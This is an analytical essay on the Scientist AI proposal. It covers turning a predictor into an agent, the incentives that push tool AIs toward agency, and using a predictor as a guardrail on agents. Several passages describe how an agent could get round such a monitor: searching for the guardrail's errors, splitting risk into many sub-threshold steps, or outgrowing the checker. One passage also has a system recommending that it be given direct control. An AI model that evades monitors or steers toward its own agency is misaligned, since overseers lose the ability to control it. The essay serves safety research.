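People can turn a predictor into an agent without retraining it. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal describes a program that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. If the goal is to make money, the program might buy shares, observe the price and query the predictor again. The combined system would pursue the goal for as long as the program ran, even though the predictor itself would have none. A language model that predicts a skilled investor's decisions could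 be turned into an agent in the same way.

Using predictions to choose actions also makes prediction errors more serious. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 50 per cent chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The plan that looks best will typically appear to have a chance of about 66 per cent, although it is no better than the others. If some errors hide a danger, a search for the best plan may also select plans with those errors.

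In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues offer a guarantee for the predictor but leave the safety of agents built on top of it to later work. The guarantee does not stop the predictor from becoming part of such an agent. They would put any actions under the control of software that people can inspect, which makes the system's goals easier to see but does not make them good.

### Competition with agents

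People may choose agents over a safe predictor if agents are more useful. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that systems limited to informing people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act. Branwen's reason is that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Even answering a question involves choosing what to calculate and which information to look for, and a system that learns from the results of those choices could become better at answering.

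A predictor can help with some of these choices. Suppose two theories are equally probable and a laboratory can run one of two experiments. Both theories predict a 50 per cent chance of a positive result in the first experiment, so its result would not help the laboratory choose between them. In the second, one theory predicts a certain positive result and the other a certain negative one, so the result would show which theory is correct. Ordinary software can calculate that the second experiment is more informative. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that scientific discovery does not need reinforcement-learning agents.

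This reply works well for experiments whose value people can calculate in advance. It is weaker for a long project with thousands of small choices, where learning from experience may take much less work. The 2026 paper allows a learned component to choose tools if success is measured by better prediction, not by an effect on the world. Such a component is still an optimiser, and its choices could affect the world even if its training didn't reward that.

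*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason for a drift towards agency. When someone asks a system for the best plan to achieve a goal, the system itself is an unusually powerful resource, so the best plan may be to let it act directly. The system could recommend this without wanting power, just because the plan would work. Its users could refuse, but would have to accept a less effective plan.

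Customer demand is another reason companies build agents, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about AI risk. The essay *llms as a planning overhang* says that non-agentic systems that are good at planning could immediately make later agents more capable.

These arguments about incentives suggest that a safe predictor would not make the world much safer if developers also built unsafe agents, unless it helped people control those agents. They don't show that a predictor must become an agent by itself, and they are not theorems or experiments about Scientist AI.

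### A predictor as a check on an agent

In response to the competition, Bengio proposes using the predictor as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and separate software blocks the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software update. With this guardrail, people could benefit from the agent's work without trusting its judgement about safety.

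The 2026 design measures how much an answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with doing nothing. If the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 without the answer and 1 in 100 with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. This rule assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which may not be true when a hospital patient needs immediate treatment.

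Many acceptable steps can also add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01. The guardrail would release them all, but if the increases add up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000, from one in a billion to roughly one in 45,000. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole period of use.

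An agent might also search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that submits 100,000 different harmful plans will get ten through on average. The 2025 proposal therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses theorems to argue that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. It also raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted agent if an equally capable trusted system existed.

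A predictor used as a guardrail only has to judge the plans that an agent invents and carries out. But if Branwen is right that agents will become more intelligent than predictors, the guardrail may fall behind. Predictors might keep up if most of an agent's ability comes from its early training to predict text, before developers reward it for results. It is unclear whether they would keep up with an agent that kept learning from its own actions.

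*AI Safety* would therefore combine the predictor with other, partly independent controls. For the software update, these could include tests on an isolated computer and a person's approval. These controls help most if they do not miss the same dangers as the predictor. A second predictor trained on the same data might miss the same danger, but an isolated test could reveal it even if both predictors had judged the update safe.
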